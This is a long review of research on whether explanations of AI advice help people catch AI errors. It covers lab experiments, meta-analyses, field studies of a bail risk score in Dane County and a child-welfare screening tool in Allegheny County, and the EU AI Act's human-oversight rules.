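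The wording of the advice can also change how readily people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and sent either medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis, so any overall difference in how people treated the groups was bias. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports that a biased AI strongly influenced people when it told them what to do. When a biased AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed as unbiased as before. Rewording advice this way is easy, but people may disregard the flag just as easily when the AI is right.

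### Explanations that depend on trust

If explanations mostly make people more willing to accept advice, designers could show them only to people who accept too little of it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested this idea by giving science questions to the public and diagnosis questions to doctors. Participants answered each of 30 questions first alone and then after seeing the AI's prediction and confidence. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

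Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore showed an argument for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Other groups saw no explanations, or saw the same kind of explanation every time. The adaptive explanations reduced under-reliance when trust was low and over-reliance when trust was high. Showing the same kind every time was less useful, and always showing arguments for the AI's answer made the doctors less accurate overall.

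In a final experiment with science questions, 60 people used a real language model, Llama 3.1, and half received adaptive explanations. The table covers only the moments when trust was low or high.

| | No explanation | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy at both extremes | 58.4% | 67.8% |

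At these extremes, the gap between how often people adopted correct and wrong contrary advice roughly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. People seem to have distinguished correct advice from wrong advice better, not just changed how readily they followed the AI overall.

The result is promising but less certain than these numbers make it look. Each group in the science experiments had about 30 people, and each group of doctors had 20. The explanations could change people's trust, so the groups may have differed in which people had low trust and on which questions. People who saw a supporting explanation also could not answer for 15 seconds, and this delay may have contributed to the result. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

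Outside an experiment, people don't rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier answers and outcomes, but their best method's estimates correlated with people's actual ratings at only 0.51. The participants also learned the correct answer each time, which a judge or a doctor may not learn for years, if at all.

### Deciding in groups

Another person might notice an error that the first one missed. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 326 Mechanical Turk workers, who all saw the AI's predictions, the original COMPAS scores, without explanations. Ninety-three people judged defendants alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, and each group had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

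| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct predictions | 63% | 76% |
| Overrode wrong predictions | 47% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.45). The d′ calculated from the first two rows is 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups, so discussion did not make people better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. A group decision also took about two and a half times as much total person-time as an individual decision.

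One possible reason, based on the chats, is that some groups used the AI to settle arguments, as in "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The AI was right for only 57% of the defendants in the pool, so it was a poor tiebreaker. Groups whose members had different ways of judging defendants relied on the AI less, but they were no more accurate.

Groups had one advantage, which was a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while the gap for groups was about two points. Chiang and colleagues randomly assigned most participants, but 22 people assigned to the group condition were moved to the individual condition because they could not form a group, which slightly weakens the comparison.

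### Keeping the two judgments apart

Berger and colleagues propose the reverse of what those groups did. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person breaks ties between another person and the AI. The first person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote among the AI and two people, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

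This procedure doesn't require anyone to judge advice. If each person is right with probability pH, the AI is right with probability pAI, and all their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where both people are right and the AI is wrong, and where the AI and the second person are right and the first person is wrong. In the earlier worked example, people were right 64% of the time and the AI was right 69% of the time, so the formula gives 72.8%. People who received the AI's advice were right 68.5% of the time.

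Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by simulation, using ten datasets from earlier experiments. The data contained about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people on skin cancer, colonoscopy videos, beer and book reviews, fake hotel reviews, faked videos, news headlines and the offenders from Fogliato and colleagues' study. For each case, they formed all possible pairs of people who had judged it without AI, applied the tie-breaking rule, and compared the results with the judgments of people who had received the AI's advice.

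The tie-breaking method was more accurate than receiving advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The advantage was largest for the least accurate people, at 8 points for the weakest third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the strongest.

The researchers also compared the method with explained advice, using another 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The method was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than guess. Because they were such weak tiebreakers, the method was less accurate than showing people the advice of the AI, which was far more accurate than they were.

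The 16 comparisons are not very varied, since eight come from beer and book reviews, seven from hotel reviews and only one from dermatologists. In one of the hotel conditions, people saw the AI's prediction and a statement of its accuracy, which isn't an explanation in the usual sense. The dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with unexplained advice, but the tie-breaking method raised their accuracy by three points.

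Berger and colleagues also used the signal detection measures described earlier to estimate discrimination (d′) and response bias, which is people's general readiness to follow the AI. If explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, d′ should have been higher in the groups with explanations. The researchers found no clear pattern in either measure.

The extra accuracy requires more work, because the method needed a second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for hotel reviews. An organization would therefore need 122 to 149 human judgments per 100 cases, compared with 100 if one person received the advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best people for disputed cases. Accuracy was 5.6 to 17 points higher than with advice when the tiebreaker came from the strongest third, but one to three points lower when the tiebreaker came from the weakest third.

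Nobody in these experiments worked as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would know that every case was disputed, which might make them more careful. The first person might become less careful, knowing that an AI was judging the same case. The researchers also did not compare the method with giving two people the AI's advice, so some of its advantage may come from adding a second person's judgment.

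### Ignoring good advice can cost more

The tie-breaking method was more accurate overall, but it caught fewer of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the method reached the right answer 11.9 percentage points less often than people who received advice. It did so 10.4 points more often when the AI was right, which was in 77% of cases.

The difference comes from disagreements. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes in which it was right, while people who received advice accepted correct advice that contradicted their own answer only 34% of the time. But tiebreakers often made the same mistakes as the AI, so they rejected only 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 80% for people who received advice.

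The published rates give a rough count of the errors in 100 cases. Correct advice contradicted people in about 21 cases, and wrong advice contradicted them in about 13.

| Errors per 100 cases | Advice | Tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 14 | 6 |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer that contradicted the first person | 3 | 7 |
| First person and AI both wrong | 10 | 10 |

People who received advice made about five times as many errors by rejecting correct advice as by giving up their own correct answers. This is evidence against the common view, shared by Buçinca and colleagues, that people do worse than the AI alone mainly because they trust it too much. Making these people more sceptical could prevent at most three errors in the second row, and could easily add more than three to the first.

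The traditional definition also counts the ten shared mistakes as over-reliance, which brings over-reliance to 13 errors, compared with 14 for under-reliance. Neither procedure corrects those ten errors, because the person has no disagreement to resolve and the case never goes to the tiebreaker.

The design of the original studies may make people look more stubborn than they are. In several of the studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the switching rates for four of the ten datasets are rough estimates from separate groups. Berger and colleagues also counted the AI as wrong when it was unsure about a headline, so people who kept a correct answer in those cases were counted as resisting wrong advice, although they had received none.

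Even so, people also under-rely on advice when they don't have to decide first. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explained advice straight away followed 64% of the wrong suggestions, or about 16 in every 100 meals. But in about 21 of every 100 meals, they failed to pick the right ingredient even though the AI had suggested it. Some of these errors may have been careless, since Buçinca and colleagues had already excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate.

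Whether a procedure should make people follow the AI more or less also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. By the rough count above, tie-breaking leads people to reject about two fewer correct answers for every extra wrong answer they accept. It is therefore the better choice unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That could well be true in a cancer clinic where the AI's errors are mostly missed tumours.

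## What the pooled studies show

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a benefit of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate, which makes small benefits easier to detect. Because the studies use different tasks, researchers first put their results on a common scale. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The result is called the standardized mean difference. In the income task of Alufaisan and colleagues, for example, people averaged 73% with explanations and 70% with predictions alone, and the standard deviation was about 10.6 points. The standardized mean difference is therefore 3 / 10.6, or about 0.28.

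The researchers then average these numbers, giving more weight to studies with more precise results. They usually use a random-effects model, which estimates the average effect while allowing the true effect to differ between settings. That average can be close to zero even if explanations help a lot with one kind of task and do harm with another.

### From nine articles to 27

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt to pool these experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found 393 articles, but only nine had suitable designs and reported the necessary numbers. People who received AI advice with explanations did much better than people with no AI, with a standardized difference of 0.59. The difference between them and people who saw only the AI's prediction was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

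The second estimate uses only 11 comparisons, and some of them are poor evidence. Two tested confidence scores, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as explanations. The largest effect, 1.36, came from a diabetes experiment with 15 people in the explanation group. The data for the COMPAS task also don't match the original study by Alufaisan and colleagues. The meta-analysis uses averages of 60.0% with explanations and 63.9% without, and a spread that would make the difference statistically significant, but the original study reported p-values above 0.75 for every comparison in that task. If the difference was in fact close to zero, the pooled estimate would rise to about 0.12, and its interval would still include zero.

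Schemmer and colleagues also found that people made better decisions with explained advice than without help when the cases were texts (0.72), but not when they were tables of facts (0.01). This difference may have little to do with the format, because seven of the eight comparisons with tables were about defendants, while most of the texts were reviews, biographies and law-school questions. Explained advice may instead help more when people judge something they can read and check than when they predict crime.

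*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 27 articles. It compares AI support that includes explanations with no AI support, using data from 4,589 participants, and with the AI's prediction alone, using data from 7,706.

| | Standardized difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
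| – studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The first two rows suggest that most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. The explanation adds a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.02), and this result does not depend on any single study. But without the four studies that Haag rated at high risk of bias, the estimated added benefit falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). A study's risk of bias is higher if, for instance, the researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups or if they drop many participants afterwards.

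The pooled studies do not show that any of the three types of explanation works better than the others. Only feature attribution has a significant benefit, but the differences between the types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are too wide to show that all three types work equally well.

Haag's selection leaves out some of the most informative experiments, including the mazes, where explanations most clearly helped people catch errors, and the recruitment experiments by Cecil and colleagues. To keep the results comparable, Haag excluded designs in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, and tasks that could not be scored as right or wrong. Haag also searched for studies of feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, so the estimate is weak evidence about explanations that language models write in prose.

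### What a difference of 0.09 amounts to

A standardized difference is hard to picture, but it can be converted back into percentage points. Unaided participants in the COMPAS task had a standard deviation of 9.24 points. With that spread, Haag's estimate amounts to:

0.09 × 9.24 = 0.83 percentage points

Out of a thousand decisions, people with explanations would get about eight more right than people with the prediction alone. The top of the interval, 0.16, would mean about 15 more correct decisions. The benefit of a prediction with an explanation over no prediction, 0.52, would mean about 48 more.

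The conversion to percentage points depends somewhat on how many cases each person judged, which was 50 in the COMPAS task. If participants had judged only 20, their scores would have varied more by chance, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, and an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would have equaled 1.1 points. Either way, the average benefit is about one percentage point.

An effect this small is nearly impossible to see in a single experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference d at the usual significance level, researchers need this many people in each arm:

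n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a d of 0.09 with 80% power takes about 1,940 people per arm, and detecting the 0.05 found in studies with low risk of bias takes about 6,300. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 people per arm, which gives about a 7% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. So when an experiment of ordinary size finds no significant benefit from explanations, it rules out a large benefit at most, and we need the pooled estimate to learn much about a small one.

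### Compared with the better of the two alone

In another large meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used a harder test, complementary performance, which requires people working with AI to do better than either the people or the AI alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and July 2023, according to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but significantly worse than the better of the people or the AI alone.

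The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In a task that involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In a task with photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That fits the evidence from reviews and defendants, where people did little better than chance on their own and had no good basis for rejecting a prediction.

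*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that either explanations or confidence scores led to complementary performance. Vaccaro's analysis tests explanations less directly than Haag's because it partly compares results from different experiments with different tasks.

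### Explanations with feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues think this conclusion is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the Vaccaro meta-analysis gave outcome feedback. Without it, participants can't learn whether strange explanations tend to come with wrong predictions.

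The researchers coded every study for whether participants received feedback and reanalysed the results. When people had both explanations and feedback, the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone, by a standardized difference of 0.30, though the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations.

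This is a correlation across studies. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger, Burton and colleagues checked the result against each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and its direction held. But only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations, and with so few, almost any shared feature could produce the pattern. In one of the four, Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, which makes complementary performance much easier to achieve, with or without feedback.

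The estimate of 0.30 also doesn't show that the explanations were responsible. It compares people who had both explanations and feedback with people or AI working alone. To isolate the explanation, we need to compare them with people who had the prediction and feedback but no explanation. Bansal and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues both made that comparison, because everyone in their experiments got feedback, and neither team found a significant benefit from explanations. (The groups without explanations in the Bansal study also saw the AI's confidence.)

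Green and Chen varied feedback at random, in an experiment too early to be included in the meta-analysis, and found that feedback made people's forecasts worse. However, their feedback group had no explanations, and the outcomes were noisy events such as a defendant missing trial. Feedback may work better when a wrong answer clearly results from a mistake. An experiment that randomly varied both explanations and feedback, on a task where people can learn from their errors, would do much to settle whether feedback helps.

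### Too little information

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that most experiments never tell participants how far to trust the AI, through feedback or any other means. If participants lack the information they need to work out the best decision, researchers can't conclude that they decided badly.

One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how many flights are late. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. A predicted delay is then correct 80% of the time if half of all flights are late, but only 31% of the time if one flight in ten is late. The AI's stated accuracy is the same in both cases, so participants can't tell from it how seriously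 to take a predicted delay.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of the 10 did so only in some conditions.

Like the hindsight problem that Guo and colleagues raised, this objection is a good reason to be careful with the word "over-reliance", but it weakens the comparison between arms much less. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a properly randomized experiment can still show that one group did better than another. A finding that people with explanations are no more accurate than people without them holds even if both groups were badly informed.

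The objection could still account for why explanations help so little. If it does, explanations should help more in studies that gave people enough information. Hullman and colleagues themselves coded Bansal and colleagues' study as one of these, and explanations made no significant difference in it. That is only one study, and pooling all such studies separately would be a better test.

Guo and colleagues calculated how well an ideal decision-maker would have done on that study's law-school questions by choosing between a person's own answer and the AI's. Participants fell well short of this. They followed the AI slightly too often overall, but this barely affected their performance. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce this. The calculation probably exaggerates what was achievable, because it assumes the ideal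 decision-maker had already learned from the answers in the data, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method.

The hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan had a different problem. Guo and colleagues found that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from consulting people's own answers, because the AI was so much more accurate. People working with the AI therefore had almost no room to outperform it, however good the explanation. In this experiment, the design does account for part of the disappointing result.

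### Too many cases in a row

Another objection is that participants agree with the AI because the experiments bore them. They often judge 20 to 50 cases in one sitting and may stop thinking after the first few. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, where 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from a list of five. The AI was wrong about one biography in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Half of the conditions included highlighted words as explanations.

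People put in less effort as they went on. In the single-session groups, the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. In the fitted trend, agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. But overall agreement with the AI also rose, so people may simply have come to trust it because it was usually right.

Short sessions were meant to distinguish between these two possibilities but didn't. People who worked in short sessions agreed with wrong predictions more often, on average, than people in the long session. Agreement with wrong predictions rose over time in the short-session group with explanations and fell slightly in the one without, the opposite of what Zhang, Tong and colleagues had hoped. With about a dozen people per group, none of these differences is reliable. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the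 short sessions may have been as tiresome as the long one.

Shorter experiments test the objection better. Jakubik and colleagues asked people about only 12 loans, and Xu and colleagues showed people only 12 photographs of moles. In both, people shown some kinds of explanation still accepted more wrong advice than people without them, though in the loan study the difference could be due to chance. Long runs of cases therefore can't be the main reason why explanations fail to expose errors, though they may well make people less careful. Long runs are also realistic in some jobs, since a radiologist may read dozens of scans in a day.

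### What pooling accuracy leaves out

Schemmer and colleagues pooled accuracy, as did Haag, and Vaccaro and colleagues pooled overall performance. None of them pooled how often people override the AI when it is wrong, which is the main weakness of these meta-analyses for judging whether people catch wrong predictions.

A small gain in accuracy can come from very different changes in behaviour. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 0.83 percentage points, as in the conversion above. The table shows three ways this could happen.

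| | Agreement with correct predictions | Override of wrong predictions | In 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People catch more errors | no change | +2.8 points | 8 more errors caught |
| People accept more good advice | +1.2 points | no change | 8 more correct predictions accepted |
| People accept more of all advice | +4.0 points | −6.6 points | 28 more correct predictions accepted, 20 fewer errors caught |

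A meta-analysis of accuracy gives the same result for all three rows. The last row is plausible, because in the experiments by Jakubik and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed even though people with explanations seemed to override fewer wrong predictions.

Researchers could pool override rates only if every study reported results separately for correct and wrong predictions or shared each participant's answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues call for such data and say that few public datasets exist. Even standard deviations can be hard to get, and Haag had to drop eight articles because the authors didn't supply them. The nearest substitute for pooled override rates is the comparison of discrimination (d′) by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, who found no clear pattern with explanations.

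## Wrong scores in real courts and agencies

In most of the experiments so far, participants' answers didn't affect whether anyone went to jail or lost custody of a child. People who make such decisions for a living may take more care, and they often have information that the model lacks. Two field studies show how they treat algorithmic scores. One is a randomized trial in a Wisconsin court, and the other examines a technical fault at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania.

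### A bail score in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges shortly after an arrest. It uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate their risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which in Dane County, Wisconsin, is either cash bail or a signature bond (release on a promise to return to court).

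The county tested the PSA in a randomized experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk numbered cases as they came in, and the court commissioner (the judicial officer who runs the first hearing) received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In every case the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job or family.

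The trial therefore compared unaided decisions with decisions made using advice and some of the facts behind it. No group saw the score without those facts, so the trial can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the score.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

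| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Released when the PSA recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Set cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The printout moved decisions towards the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Commissioners still released nearly half of the people for whom the PSA recommended bail. The overall use of bail hardly changed, because the extra bail decisions and the extra releases cancelled out. In one hearing reported by the Associated Press (2019), the commissioner called the case "a close call" and followed the PSA.

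It is harder to measure whether these decisions became more accurate. A commissioner can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The second mistake can't be observed, because nobody knows what that person would have done if released on a signature bond.

Randomization gets around this. The share of people who would commit no crime if released should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. If commissioners with the printout release more of these people, they must be setting unnecessary bail for correspondingly fewer. So although nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions in either group, the difference between the groups is known:

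change in mistakes = change in releases followed by a crime − change in releases followed by no crime

In the counts Imai and colleagues published for new crimes, the mistake rate was about two percentage points lower with the printout, but the rough 95% interval runs from nine points lower to six points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between the people arrested, and found no significant improvement. They also looked separately at the PSA's bail and release recommendations and found no clear sign that commissioners overrode the PSA in the right cases. The first-year data make a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

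Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail. When the outcome measured is new crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that unaided decisions are clearly better than the PSA alone only if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarize the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, commissioners granted signature bonds in 45% of cases when they saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group had new criminal activity, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

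Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons: the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. Both make the trial a weak test of whether commissioners can spot wrong scores. Choosing carefully which scores to follow gains very little if high and low scores mean nearly the same thing.

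A related trial in four Utah counties found a similar shift. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. Judges were much harsher than the PSA. They disagreed with it in about 58% of cases when they didn't see it and 52% when they did, mostly because they set bail where it recommended release. Seeing the PSA made judges more lenient, and whether that improved their decisions depends on how bad one considers cash bail to be compared with a new crime. The increased leniency doesn't show that judges could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

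Such shifts may also fade. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they first received a risk score but later relied on it less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same pattern among judges in Kentucky.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the agency should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records on the family. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

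A fault in the tool's database queries wrongly set some inputs to zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports, leaving out those the agency was legally required to investigate. Most displayed scores were right or close, but some were far off.

Workers did use the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have labelled mandatory if it had worked properly. Afterwards, they investigated 71%.

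But they overrode the screen more often when it was wrong, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests the workers' extra concern was justified. Scores that were too high made little difference to workers' decisions, except at the very top of the scale.

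This is probably because the hotline workers had information that crowd workers in the recidivism experiments lacked. They heard the caller's account and could open the county records that the tool drew on, where the information was still correct. If the tool had counted a family's past contact with the agency as zero, a worker could see the real history. The hotline workers had also done the job without a score before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

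This makes the fault one of the most direct tests available of whether people catch errors, although the tool gave no explanations. The score was wrong because the software had used the wrong facts, so a person with the right ones had a fair chance of deciding better. In the recidivism experiments, a "wrong" prediction was often the best one anybody could have made from the facts. But people with good evidence can still miss errors, as did the physicians who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI.

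The study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the fault didn't affect cases at random and no group of workers handled the same cases without a score. Workers who relied mostly on the call and the records would have gone against many wrong scores without noticing they were wrong. That still protects children, but it doesn't show that people can recognize a wrong score. Some of the recalculated scores also reflect later changes to the records, such as a different person being named as the perpetrator. If investigations led to some of those changes, the link between higher correct scores and workers' decisions to investigate would look stronger than it was.

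De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the false zeros if the screen had explained the score by listing its inputs. But workers might equally have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this, since people who saw an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence.

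### Trials of the explanation itself

To learn which would happen, an agency would have to show staff the score with an explanation in a random half of its cases and the score alone in the rest. No such trial is known in a court, lender, welfare agency or hospital, though one may exist.

The nearest example is Lane and colleagues' experiment at the MIT Solve competition, where explanations made evaluators of real entries more likely to follow the AI but didn't improve their decisions. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two much larger field experiments, with 18,947 and 30,973 French job seekers, that varied the information shown with job recommendations. But the job seekers were choosing vacancies for themselves, and a recommendation that one person ignores can't be scored as wrong the way a risk label can.

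The Dane County design would suit such a trial well. A clerk could print the explanation only for even-numbered cases, and the same calculation would show whether the explanation reduced mistakes.

### What the law expects of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch errors in "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, lending, public benefits, policing and courts. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

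Article 86 covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI system. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision has the right to ask the organization that made it for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation comes after the decision, so it can't help the reviewer avoid a mistake.

As of December 2026, the Article 14 duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, without changing what they require. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the reform mostly gave the EU more time. Article 86 had the same original start date but is in a different chapter of the Act, so it may already apply. However, the right it grants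 depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the main rules for those systems are delayed.

Ben Green, who ran the crowd experiments on defendants and loans with Chen, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human is supposedly there to correct them and takes the blame when things go wrong. Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that its form of oversight works, and then let the public review the plan.

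The experiments support the first argument for reviewers who see only what the model sees. Allegheny County is a counterexample, since its workers had better information and often didn't follow wrong scores. But the Allegheny evidence also fits Green's proposal, because an agency could be asked to produce evidence of this kind. Dane County went further than most by running a trial. But Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final results.

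Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but the earlier experiments with general warnings suggest awareness alone has little effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out more demanding conditions, including training on cases where the system is known to be wrong and a guarantee that overriding it won't damage a reviewer's career. These conditions are sensible, but they need testing too.

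A common reply to this criticism is that explanations have other purposes. A defendant who learns that three missed court dates went into a score can show that one of them was somebody else's. A court hearing an appeal can check whether an agency relied on something the law forbids. An auditor who compares thousands of explanations may notice that an input is suspiciously often zero, even if no single reviewer would. Researchers used the visible formula in the house-price experiments in a similar way.

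The experiments didn't measure whether explanations help people win appeals or find faults in audits, so their poor results aren't evidence for or against these uses. An explanation is useful for an appeal or an audit only if it accurately describes how the model produced the score. If a language model wrote the explanation afterwards, a defendant may contest reasons that played no part in the score.
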